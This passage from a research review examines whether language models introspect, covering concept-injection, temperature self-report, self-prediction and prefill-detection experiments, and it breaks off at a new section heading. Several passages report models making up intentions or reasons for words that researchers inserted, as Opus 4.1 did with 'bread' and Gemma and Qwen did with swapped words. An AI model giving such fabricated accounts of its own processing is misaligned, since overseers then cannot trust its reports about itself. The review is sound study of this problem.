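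Shrinking the gap also cannot raise the probability of "yes" above one half, because at a gap of zero the two answers are equally likely. Gemma's detection rate of 63.8% after Macar and colleagues' change is well above that, so something must have been pushing it towards "yes", though that could still be a bias. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked about a different model as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at layer 30, where its answers about itself stood out, at one strength it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Yes rates were higher for the real question, so there is still some detection to explain at those layers, but less than if the raw rates were taken at face value.

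### The first word and the rest

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues avoid both the yes-or-no question and the problem that a model can read its own earlier words. They show a model ten labelled words and inject a concept at one of them or at none. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none", and they score only the first token of its answer. The visible text is the same in every case, so the model cannot get the answer by reading it.

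Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, Llama 3.1 8B picked the right position in 44% of injected trials, Qwen3-4B in 54% and Gemma 3 12B in 66%. If injection only made the models unsure, they should have shifted from "none" to all ten labels equally and been right at most about 10% of the time. With random patterns of the same size, Gemma never picked the right position, and the other two models picked it in under 7% of trials.

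These figures should be discounted somewhat. Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, and they injected them at or near the first layers, far from the depth that suited Opus 4.1. False alarms were also sometimes common. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 4 of 30 unaltered prompts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also doubt that models can tell altered activations from an odd input, but that is a separate question from whether the route stays inside the model.

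Zou and colleagues also traced how the answer forms across attention heads, the many small units that make up attention. One group of heads, the "gate", affects whether the model reports a position at all, while one or two heads in a later layer, the "router", help select which position it reports. When they reset the gate heads to their values from an unaltered run, the model tended to answer "none" even if the router heads still carried the position. They take this as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion, since the position does not simply turn into a label. The result shows that the report takes more than one step, but a gate could affect whether the model reports a position without representing anything as the model's own state.

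A correct first word can therefore meet both conditions of the internality requirement, and at least in Zou and colleagues' task it reflects more than general uncertainty. The name of the concept comes later in the reply and is harder to assess. It often meets the inference condition, because "Yes, I detect an injected thought" gives no clue to the name. But an injection that is still running can make the model produce the name without recognizing anything.

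Switching the injection off before the reply begins rules out that explanation. When Lederman and Mahowald did this with Qwen, detection hardly changed. Mentions of the concept fell sharply for injections at layers 50 to 90, as the leakage account predicts. They showed no significant change for injections at layers 20 to 40, so there the model must have used what the injection left in the cache. A member of Pearson-Vogel's team similarly noted, in reply to Sridharan, that their experiments stop the injection before the model answers. But Lederman and Mahowald caution that what remains in the cache may simply make the word more likely, without the model recognising where the word came from.

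The details a model adds after naming the concept have the least support. Lindsey regards only the detection and the concept as verified, and warns that the model may have made up the rest. After writing "constellations", Opus 4.1 added that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. It could think of both from the word it had just written, without access to its activations.

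## Whether an outside reader could do as well

Lindsey's internality requirement concerns the route from a state to a report. Song and colleagues set the route aside and compare the report with what someone else could have found out. They define introspection in AI as any process that reveals the AI's internal states more reliably than a third party "without special knowledge of the situation" could manage with the same amount of computation or less. If R is reliability and C is computational cost, a model's process P counts as introspection only if

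R(P) > R(Q) for every third-party process Q with C(Q) ≤ C(P)

P can be fairly unreliable, as long as every alternative is less reliable. The phrase about special knowledge presumably excludes people like the developer who chose the temperature, who can report it correctly without having to work it out.

Song and colleagues begin with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, shows them the thermometer when they wake, and asks whether they have a fever. The person reads the thermometer and answers correctly. The fever helped cause this accurate answer, so it meets Comșa and Shanahan's definition, but few people would call it introspection. A model that works out its sampling temperature from its own sentence seems to be doing much the same thing.

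The example supports the new definition less than it first appears to. Suppose the experimenter shows the reading only to the sleeper, and there is no other thermometer. The sleeper can now report the fever more reliably than any outsider could with the same resources, so the report meets the definition, even though the sleeper is still only reading a thermometer. The problem in the original case seems to be how the sleeper gets the information, which is Lindsey's concern.

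Song and colleagues' practical reason is stronger. People want models to introspect so that they can check a model's honesty or calibration without external evaluators. If an evaluator could do as well by the same method, the self-report adds nothing. Song and colleagues apply this argument to Comșa and Shanahan's suggestion that a model might write and judge its sample in a hidden monologue, since a third party could prompt the model for another sample and judge that. The reply works for temperature if both requests use the same setting. It works less well for a state that exists in only one conversation, such as a doubt that came up in hidden reasoning. A user who cannot see the reasoning may have no way to learn of the doubt except from the model's report.

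### Two studies of temperature reports

The Gemini models that Comșa and Shanahan used were no longer available by June 2025, so Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The model wrote the sentence and then judged whether its own temperature was HIGH or LOW. Each model answered the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, giving 567 responses per model.

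The models' answers depended mostly on the adjective. Every model nearly always answered HIGH after a crazy sentence and LOW after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. The subject of the sentence mattered less, though three of the four models answered HIGH more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants.

The second study compared models' judgements of themselves with other models' judgements of them, much as psychologists compare people's explanations of their own behaviour with observers' guesses. Song and colleagues took the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 and below or 1.5 and above, up to 324 from each model. They showed each sentence, with a description of its prompt, to all four models and asked whether the temperature had been high or low. Neither the model that had written the sentence nor the other models did better than guessing. The models' original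 judgements of their own temperature were no more accurate than other models' judgements of it.

The comparison was slightly uneven. A model judging itself at a temperature of 1.5 also sampled its verdict at 1.5, which makes some verdicts wrong by chance, while the outside judges ran at 0. On the other hand, the model could read both the sentence and its own reflection, while the judges had only the sentence, although a high temperature can garble the reflection as much as the sentence.

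The design also pushed accuracy towards 50%. Half of the sentences came from low settings and half from high ones, so a model that always answers HIGH to "crazy" and LOW to "factual" is right exactly half the time on those prompts. Such a model can beat chance only on the neutral third. Even if it were right on 80% of the neutral sentences, its overall accuracy would be only (50 + 50 + 80)/3 = 60%. The pooled figures are therefore a poor measure of how well models do on the plain request that Comșa and Shanahan used.

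Near-chance accuracy is still awkward for the lightweight account. A model that writes a crazy sentence at temperature 1.8 and answers HIGH is right, but it would have given the same answer at 0.2. Song and colleagues conclude that models can appear to introspect by the lightweight definition, but their results suggest that most of these reports fail even that definition. However, Comșa and Shanahan left the measurement to others and claimed only that some reports qualify. The one about relentless hordes probably still does.

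The low scores in Song and colleagues' study are evidence that these models have no privileged access to their temperature, since a model with such access should have beaten chance. The architecture already implied this, because the temperature setting never enters the activations. But the study cannot show that outsiders infer the temperature from such sentences as well as the model that wrote them, because nobody did so successfully. The evidence that models judge by style comes from the first study.

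The abstract that Song and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, repeats the 2025 wording and mentions no newer models. The test can't be run on some newer models because their temperature is fixed. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2, for example, accept only the default of 1.0, according to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Researchers could repeat the studies on open models such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which still let the experimenter choose the temperature, as the tests in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* show.

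### What the outsider is allowed to do

Whether a model meets the definition depends on who counts as a third party. The definition must limit the third party's resources, because an outsider with unlimited computing power could simulate the whole model and match any report it made. Song and colleagues measure those resources in computation rather than money, so a difference that comes only from better hardware does not matter. With this limit, introspection amounts to learning something with less computation than an outsider would need.

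In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour so that it could answer questions about its response to a prompt, such as what the second character would be, without writing the response. They then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new kinds of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do this by self-simulation, in which it computes internally what it would say and then reads off the property in question.

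Song and colleagues cite this result as evidence of privileged self-access, but it doesn't seem to pass their own test. A third party can give Llama the original prompt and look at the second character. With the temperature at 0, as in Binder and colleagues' main test, that method is essentially always right. It also takes no more computation than self-prediction, for which the model has to process the same prompt plus a question about it. Song and colleagues do let the third party prompt the model, because they rely on such prompting to rule out the hidden monologue as introspection.

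Sometimes the limit on computation favours the model instead. Singh and colleagues discuss a study in which Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to choose between two condos, two refrigerators and so on according to randomly generated weights for five features, then asked it to report the weights. An outsider confined to one conversation could not know them. Singh and colleagues point out that an outsider who can sample the model's choices could estimate the weights, as the experimenters did. But estimating five weights from two-way choices takes many runs, while the model can state them in one short answer. With equal computation, the model might well do better than the outsider, even though its reports were only moderately accurate (they had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices).

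The outside reader may also be much simpler than a language model. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had asked models to predict, from labelled examples, how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false one in the prompt, such as Rome. Singh and colleagues trained a small classifier on only the lists of numbers the model starts with for "France" and "Rome", before any layer has processed them. On the measure for the remembered fact, the classifier scored 57% to Gemma 3 27B's 48%, and 50% to Llama 3 70B's 46%. The models may have used internal information, but they could have reached their scores without it.

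An outside reader who can see the activations is harder for the model to outdo than one who sees only the transcript. Lederman and Mahowald, two of Song's co-authors, later credited Lindsey with demonstrating privileged access. That is right if the outsider has only the transcript, because the text before the model's answer is the same with or without an injection. But Singh and colleagues describe a rule that reports tampering whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If injections reliably make them that large, the rule would do better than Claude Opus 4.1's 20%. It would also take very little computation. In Llama 3 8B, a simple test on one position's activations takes about 4,096 multiplications, whereas producing one more token takes roughly 8 billion.

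Finding a test that works can take a lot of resources, and the definition doesn't specify whether to count them. If they don't count, a model could stop introspecting on a state because a researcher had trained a good classifier for it, even though the model hadn't changed. This makes sense if the aim is to decide whose report to rely on. But it is an odd account of what the model is doing, since nobody thinks a better brain scanner would stop people from introspecting.

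An exact copy of the model is a harder case because, given the transcript and the weights, it can rebuild the activations and answer the same question just as reliably with the same amount of computation. If copies count as third parties, no ordinary self-report can pass the test. The natural fix is to treat a copy's answer as the model's own, and to let outsiders use as evidence anything the model writes or computes except its answers to questions about itself.

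### Advantages that come from similarity

Even a clear advantage over another model may not come from introspection. Someone who predicts their own taste in music better than a stranger does may be relying on what they know about people with their upbringing. A twin who grew up in the same house would be a fairer comparison.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for such twins among 21 open models. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of them grammatical:

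ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The other measure, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model which sentence is better and comparing the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than any other model's. But similar models have similar probabilities, and every model is most similar to itself, so some advantage would appear anyway. In outline, they therefore fitted

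correlation(ΔMeta of A, ΔDirect of B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × [A is B]

where the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Introspection predicts that c is positive.

They found no such effect. The most similar models were versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used to start training, and these predicted each other's probabilities about as well as their own. After accounting for similarity, the correlation was about 0.05 higher for unrelated models than for a model paired with itself, whereas introspection should make it lower. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, showed the same pattern. No correlation in the grammar experiment exceeded 0.25, so the models' answers about sentences had little to do with the probabilities that they or other models used to write them.

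This makes the result from *Looking Inward* less secure. GPT-4o was trained on Llama's answers but was never much like Llama. Binder and colleagues have a partial reply. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed to match, even though that training contained no facts about the new behaviour. Similarity between two fixed models does not obviously explain this change.

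Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave about ten models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, tasks such as naming the fifth word of a reply they had not yet written. Without any special training, the models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). This result supports only a limited conclusion, because it compares each model with an average over other models, while Song's definition requires a model to beat the best outsider. The other models also did not include a near-twin of the model being predicted.

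The same confusion affects methods that train a model to describe activations in words. A November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reports that these methods usually work better when the describer starts as a copy of the model that produced the activations, and treats this as support for privileged access. Singh and colleagues give a more mundane explanation, which is that the copy already works in the original model's internal format, whereas any other model must first learn to translate it.

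Similarity between models can hide a real advantage as well as create a false appearance of one. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict from activations whether a model would answer a question correctly. Classifiers that used another model's activations mostly did as well as those that used the model's own. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so a classifier that perfectly predicted when Gemma would succeed would also be right about Llama about 80% of the time, without any information about Llama.

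When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. So a model's activations contain some information about its memory that its peers' activations lack. The result doesn't show whether the model can report this information, because classifiers made the predictions.

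### A model that used its own token scores

The method in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* shows how much the answer depends on which outside reader is used. It estimates a text's temperature from the scores a model gave to the sampled tokens. In tests on 200-token texts, most models estimated the temperature of their own writing well, except at the extremes. At very low settings, the text hardly changes with the temperature, so there is little to measure. The errors at high settings remain unexplained.

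A model's own scores are valuable evidence of the temperature of its text, but a closely related model's scores can work nearly as well. Qwen3-8B could estimate the temperature of Qwen3-4B's text almost as accurately as that of its own. Gemma 3 1B's estimates for Qwen3-14B's text, however, were almost unrelated to the true temperatures.

A model might be able to use this evidence about itself. The cache may contain traces, left by late-layer activations, of what the model expected to write, and the model could compare these with what it did write. Song's models showed no sign of doing this, since a model that relied on its own expectations should not have been so easily misled by a request for a crazy sentence.

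If some future model did judge its temperature this way, it would do better than a reader who had only the transcript and an unrelated model, but it would have little advantage over a sibling model. It would do worse than someone with its weights, who could score the whole sentence in a single pass, using less computation than the model needs to write a paragraph about it. Whether the process counted as introspection would therefore depend on which outside reader the model was compared with.

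### Limiting the outsider to the text

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, avoid some of this by specifying what the outsider knows. They define a model as having "strict privileged access" to a quantity if an observer who knows only its input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity, while the model can access it because its internal states encode it. The definition ignores computational requirements and whether someone with the model's weights could do better, so neither a low-compute classifier nor an exact copy of the model counts against privileged access.

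They present the definition as inspired by Song and colleagues, whose second study they describe as showing that an outside model can infer the temperature from the text. That overstates the result, since the outside models performed at chance. The definition is stricter than the lightweight one but in one respect more lenient than Song's, because it allows for facts that an outsider could easily read from the activations. It also doesn't specify how skilled the observer must be. A sibling model that sees only text might recover a temperature that a human reader could not.

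The experiment borrows from neurofeedback, in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. The model must repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns while trying to raise a score that a classifier computes from the model's activations, for example from how positive they are. Since the sentence stays the same and nothing in the conversation explains the score, a reader cannot tell what the model should change, though the model could in principle find out by trying.

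Aoki and colleagues ran this on four Llama and Qwen models, with classifiers for sentiment, morality and truth. They compared runs that rewarded one direction, such as positive sentiment, with runs that rewarded the opposite. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, but all the effects were small, and more than half of the 45 came from the sentiment data. In the sentiment runs at the middle layer, activations became more positive over time even when the scores were random. Some of the significant differences may not reflect access, because the scores are text, and a long series of high scores could affect a model's activations even if the model could not detect what they measured.

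The task also requires more than introspection does, since a person can notice a mood without being able to change it on request. Aoki and colleagues accept that a model could fail the task and still have privileged access. Success would be good evidence of privileged access, though Singh and colleagues would still ask whether the model represented its state as its own.

Restricting the outsider to the text works well as a rule for experiments, because researchers then know exactly which clues to remove. But as a definition of introspection, it wrongly excludes feelings that other people can plainly see, as do Lindsey's inference condition and Song's definition.

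## How a model tells its own words from inserted ones

These comparisons assume that the model wrote the text it judges, but anyone who controls the context can insert other text. In *Raising the Bar for LLM Introspection*, Kind (2025) imagines a model running at a high temperature that finishes a reply someone else has written up to the last word. The inserted text is Gemini's low-temperature answer about elephants, without the final verdict. The model wrongly adds LOW because its own high temperature had no part in producing the text.

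A model can use a message's role label as a clue to who wrote it. Chat software labels the model's messages Assistant, the person's messages User, and the developer's instructions System. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 150 short, neutral descriptions, placed each one under each of the three labels, and asked 25 open models who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B had written none of the texts, but it answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 when the label was Assistant and at most 0.07 when it was User or System. Only seven of the 25 models claimed Assistant messages noticeably more often than the others, even with a low threshold of ten percentage points.

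Li and colleagues then changed the activations that carry the label. At each layer they found the eight directions along which a message differs most between the Assistant and User roles. If *x* is the list of numbers for a message in the Assistant role, *y* is the list for the same text in the User role, and the columns of *B* are the eight directions, the altered list is

x′ = x + (y − x)BBᵀ

This replaces the part of *x* that lies along those directions and keeps the rest. In all six models they edited, the rate of "you" fell to 7% or less, though the models could still report the last number in the message. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message as their own, but the size of the effect varied widely. Formatting alone can also change the answer. Qwen's software puts an empty reasoning block before Assistant messages, and when Li and colleagues left it out, the probability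 of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10 (or 0.63 if the model reasoned first). So a model that treats a message as its own may be relying on a label that anyone who formats the conversation can set.

### Immunity to misidentification

Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that this kind of dependence rules out introspection. Suppose someone writes a paragraph about elephants and then judges, from its style alone, whether they felt anxious or confident while writing it. A confused paragraph suggests anxiety, and the person may well be right. But they could judge a stranger's paragraph the same way, so Zakharova counts this as an inference about past behaviour.

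The model's judgment about its temperature has the same structure. The model concludes that the writer of the sentence was running at a high temperature, assumes that it wrote the sentence, and infers that it is running at a high temperature. If a user has pasted in another model's sentence, the model can be right about the writer's temperature but wrong about who the writer was. Philosophers call this an error through misidentification.

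The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker argued that this mistake is impossible in introspection. A person who feels hungry in the usual way can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" They may be wrong that the feeling is hunger, but not about whose feeling it is. This is called immunity to error through misidentification. Shoemaker's explanation was that being hungry directly causes a person to believe that they are hungry, so they never have to work out whose hunger it is.

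The philosopher Gareth Evans agreed that no such step takes place but put more weight on the source of the information. I normally feel the position of only one body, so if I feel an arm move, I don't also need to establish that the arm is mine. If someone connected my nerves to another person's arm, I could mistake that arm for my own. For Shoemaker, this possibility of error shows that my judgement depended on an identification after all. Evans would say that I am using something that only resembles my ordinary bodily sense. He also thought that in some such cases the word "I" would fail to refer to anyone. *Supplement to Self-Consciousness* (Smith, 2024) gives the example of someone who gets introspective information from one person and bodily experience from another.

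Zakharova relies mainly on Evans's idea that introspection needs information that is already about oneself, without a further belief about who it concerns. Text doesn't meet this requirement, because anyone can use it to reach the same conclusion about its writer. She suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. In Song and colleagues' version of that test, neither the writer nor the outside judges did better than chance.

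But one could also use Evans to defend the model. In ordinary use, everything in the Assistant's turn comes from the model, much as everything I feel in my arm comes from my arm. A prefill would then be like the crossed nerves, an abnormal case that does not discredit the normal one. The defence gains some support from the fact that the label changes many models' activations even when nobody asks them about authorship. But 12 of Li and colleagues' 25 models showed no special mark for Assistant messages. Prefills have also been an ordinary tool for developers, unlike crossed nerves, which a philosopher invented. I think the defence shows that text is not always the wrong kind of information, but it doesn't make a model's judgement about its text immune.

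### Whether people's self-knowledge is always immune

People also learn about themselves in ways that allow misidentification. The woman who sees an angry face in the mirror might be looking at her twin sister, and someone reading an old diary might mistake a brother's entry for their own. Zakharova can accept these cases, since she would not call either one introspection.

Cases that feel direct are harder for her. If I received another person's memory of a walk, I might seem to remember taking it myself. Philosophers disagree about whether that would be a failure of immunity or just not a real memory. *Introspective misidentification* (2015) discusses real twins joined at the head and brain, and argues that one twin may be introspectively aware of a mental state outside her own mind, which she could then mistake for her own. If that is right, introspection does not logically require immunity.

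Other proposed counterexamples are weaker. Some people with psychosis experience thoughts in their own minds as someone else's, but Zakharova notes, following Salje, that this is the opposite error. Immunity rules out claiming someone else's state as one's own, whereas these people fail to claim a state that is theirs. Lane and Liang, in *Self-Consciousness and Immunity*, appeal to a disorder in which patients disown a limb and to an illusion of having swapped bodies. A reply, *Somatoparaphrenia, the Body Swap Illusion, and Immunity to Error through Misidentification*, argues that neither is a counterexample.

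A belief that is immune to misidentification can still be wrong. For example, someone can be wrong that the feeling they have is hunger. *IEM and Subjectivity* (2019) argues that immunity cannot replace traditional forms of epistemic security in theories of self-knowledge. A report can also be reliable without immunity. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model judges a writer's temperature correctly 80% of the time and that 95% of the text in its turn is its own. The other 5% carries no information about its own setting, so reports based on it are right 50% of the time. Overall, the model's reports will be right 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 78.5% of the time, so misidentification lowers its accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

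Zakharova's argument is therefore strongest as a reason not to call the elephant case "introspection". It doesn't show that such reports are useless or settle cases where a model has more to go on than the text. Even private information can be attributed to the wrong source, as when someone else has written in a locked diary, and the same might be true of cached activations.

### The prefilled word

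Lindsey tested what else a model uses in another experiment from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asks what word it thinks about.
2. Lindsey fills in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread".
3. The user asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Models typically reply that it was an accident.
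4. Lindsey runs the conversation again, but adds the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it processes the sentence, before the forced word.

With the injection, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often and made up reasons for having thought of it. In the "bread" example, it called its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it, but in another example it confidently defended the word.

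Lindsey ran 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. He injected a random other word to check that the effect did not come merely from disturbing the model. He also injected the matching concept later, during the question about whether the word was an accident, and this had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the forced word. The model could still copy out the sentence correctly, which suggests that the injection had not simply overwritten the text.

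The effect was strongest at a layer slightly more than halfway through the model. The layer two-thirds of the way through, which worked best for detecting injected thoughts, had no effect here. Lindsey concludes that the two tasks use different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects of the Claude models he tested, though he used each model's best layer and injection strength. Replies that accepted the word and then backed away from it also counted as acceptance, so the figures may overstate how firmly the model accepted the word as its own.

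To judge whether it meant to say "bread", a model needs some estimate of how likely it was to say it. It could work this out afresh from the sentence, or it could consult a prediction that it computed before the word appeared. Lindsey thinks Opus 4.1 does at least some of the second. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, he suggests that certain attention heads could make the comparison:

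match = q(word in the reply) · k(word predicted earlier)

Here *q* is a list of numbers a later position uses to search the cache, and *k* is the key at an earlier position. Their product is large when the two match. He has not shown that the model works this way.

If he is right, this is a mixed case, because the model reads "bread" in the transcript, as any reader could, and checks it against an earlier internal state that the transcript does not contain. The text is the same with and without the injection, so the text alone cannot explain why the model's verdict changes. It could explain the usual verdict, though, because any reader can see that "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about a clock.

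The experiment is good evidence that the model's verdict depends on earlier activations, but weaker evidence that the model remembers what it planned to say. The injection acts on the sentence itself, before the model would choose its answer, so it may make the sentence seem related to bread. A model that then worked out afresh what it would have said could find "bread" natural without consulting any stored prediction. The copying test shows that the model could still read the words, but not that the sentence still meant the same to it.

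When the model accepts the word, it is also wrong. Lindsey chose "bread", and the model takes the choice to have been its own. This is very close to the error that immunity is supposed to exclude, and information inside the model produced it. So an internal route does not guarantee immunity either. (Nor did the model necessarily recognise the prefill when it called the word an accident, since both of the answers on offer assume that the model said it.)

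### Replacing what the model stored about the question

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoided artificial concept patterns by swapping real cached activations between conversations. They asked Llama-3.1-70B either to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, or to describe haggis. When they let the model choose the food, they started its answer with "Haggis is". The model finished the answer and then reported whether someone had prefilled the beginning. Across five such topics, it gave the correct verdict with probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

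They then replaced the cached keys and values for the user's words with those from the haggis question. The probability of the "prefilled" verdict dropped below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth, chemical elements. Conversely, when the model had chosen its own food and they swapped in the cache from the haggis question, it wrongly reported a prefill. They produced this false alarm in all eight topics they tried, although the best moment for the swap varied.

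The transcript was the same before and after each swap, so style alone cannot explain the change. Asvin G. and Lindsey infer that the model stores an intention at the user's words and compares it with the answer. The swap worked even when they made it after the model had finished answering, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to give a verdict.

However, a simpler explanation is that the model could reach both verdicts by checking whether the answer fits the question. Later steps can read the user's words only through those cached entries, so the swap also changes the question the model can look up. If the question now appears to be about haggis, "Haggis is" looks like a natural start and an answer about pizza looks wrong. Lindsey's copying test partly guards against this explanation in the "bread" experiment, but the haggis experiment has no equivalent test.

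Models also respond differently to their own text when they aren't asked about it. When each of five models read answers by all five, its predictions were most confident on its own answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of this to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token is. But that signal does not seem to drive the model's explicit verdict on whether it wrote the text. When they applied only the part of the swap along the directions for surprise and confidence, the verdict did not change. Applying only the remaining part reproduced the whole effect.

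### Words changed during writing

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, found a similar gap between what models register and what they report. He asked 19 open models factual questions and replaced each "the" they wrote with an unrelated word before they continued. In every model, the tokens after a swap were more surprising than in an undisturbed answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats on average, which means the typical token was 1.06 to 1.7 times less probable.

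Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies mentioned that a word was out of place, but fewer than 0.1% mentioned that a word had been substituted. Some models took responsibility for the word. Gemma 3 27B explained a stray "scarf" by saying it "was trying to be playful", and Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat". Like Opus 4.1 with "bread", these models made up an intention for a word they had not chosen.

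The test was difficult because nobody asked the models about tampering and the substitutions continued during any attempt to comment. Most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the odd word. A strange word makes the next few tokens harder to predict in anyone's text, so the rise in surprise is not evidence that a model detected interference. The results do show that a model can treat an inserted word as its own even when its predictions reflect that something is odd.

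### Finding edits in a story

Models do better when the task is to find the edit. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had a model write a story, then had the same model or another one change part of it. The model that wrote the story then had to identify the changed part. Across 36,000 stories, six leading models consistently did better than chance. They did worse on longer stories and had the most trouble with changes near the beginning or end.

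Style could explain much of this success. Accuracy varied widely between pairs of models, and some models' edits were far easier to find than others', as one would expect if their writing stood out. An edit can also break the plot or repeat something, which any careful reader might notice. A third model that had written neither the story nor the edit would be a useful comparison. If it found the edits equally well, the original writer could have found them without recognising anything as its own.

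A model may still be better than an outsider at recognising its own style. Ackerman and Panickssery, in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could tell its writing from people's, while the version without chat training could not. They think the chat model probably learned this from experience with its own outputs during that training. They also found an activation pattern that made the model claim or disclaim texts regardless of who had written them. This kind of recognition relies on style rather than memory of having written the text, so the model would mistake a good enough imitation for its own work.

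The stories that a model edited itself are the best test of whether style alone explains how models find edits. The original and edited parts have the same style, so a model that still found the edit would need another clue. That clue could be a trace of what it had been about to write or an awkward break in the plot. Researchers could tell these apart by keeping the edited story fixed and changing only the activations from before the edit, as Lindsey did with "bread".

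## Reports that do not depend on reading earlier words

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this with a whole conversation, keeping every word fixed and changing only the cached activations. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and followed four steps:

1. Write the first exchange in advance, including the model's reply.
2. Add the pattern for one of nine concepts, such as "love" or "programming", at layers 21 to 42 while the model computes its cache for that exchange.
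3. Remove the pattern and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought in its previous message.
4. Begin the model's answer with "The answer is" and measure the probability that the next token is "yes".

The transcript is the same with and without the injection, so the model can't detect the injection by reading its earlier words. The injection also ends before the question, unlike in Lindsey's injected-thoughts experiment, so any change in the answer must come through the cache.

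### Detection with the text held fixed

When the researchers only described the set-up, the probability of "yes" averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document to the first message that explained how the cache carries information forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without one. To compare prompts, they averaged the rates of correct answers with and without an injection:

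accuracy = ½ × [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)]

With the document, this comes to ½ × (39.9% + 99.2%), or about 70%, where guessing would give 50%.

The reason the document helps is unclear. It lengthens the text over which the pattern is added, but filler of the same length had little effect on the answers to this question. The model did at least as well when the prompt falsely said that researchers had retrained its weights, so it did not need a true account of the method. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38% because the model then said yes in 97% of the trials without an injection. Such large changes suggest that the prompt affects how readily a model says yes, so no single detection rate measures what the model can detect.

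The final answer may also understate what the model has computed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a method called the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. The difference between injected and normal runs appeared at about layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Training that discourages a model from making strange claims about itself could explain the drop, but the researchers did not test this.

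In a separate test, they gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts, in shuffled order, and asked which one they had injected. They measured how much its answers revealed in bits of mutual information:

I = Σ P(i, j) log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that the researchers injected concept *i* and the model picked concept *j*. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The best result was 1.66 bits, roughly the information gained by narrowing nine candidates to three. The model identified "programming" almost every time but never "cats" or "bread".

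That figure is the best result from 24 prompts and comes from layer 62, before the signal fades, so it measures what researchers can read inside the model, not what the model reports. The figure was 1.05 bits under the prompt that gave 39.9% detection. Because the model must answer with a number from a shuffled list, a tendency to say "love" would not be enough to produce the right answer. But if traces of "love" remain in the cache, they might make that item on the list stand out, and the model could pick its number without registering that "love" had been injected.

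The control questions also leave some doubt about whether the model detects the injection. Injecting a concept shifted answers to obvious factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, by less than 0.2 percentage points, but a general loss of confidence would hardly show on such questions. Questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better test. Answers to these shifted by up to 25.8 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. With the explanatory document, however, answers to the injection question shifted by 39.1 points, more than for any control. Random patterns of the same size raised "yes" answers by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. The effect is therefore not just noise, though part of it may come from the model's uncertainty.

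### Subtracting what the words reveal

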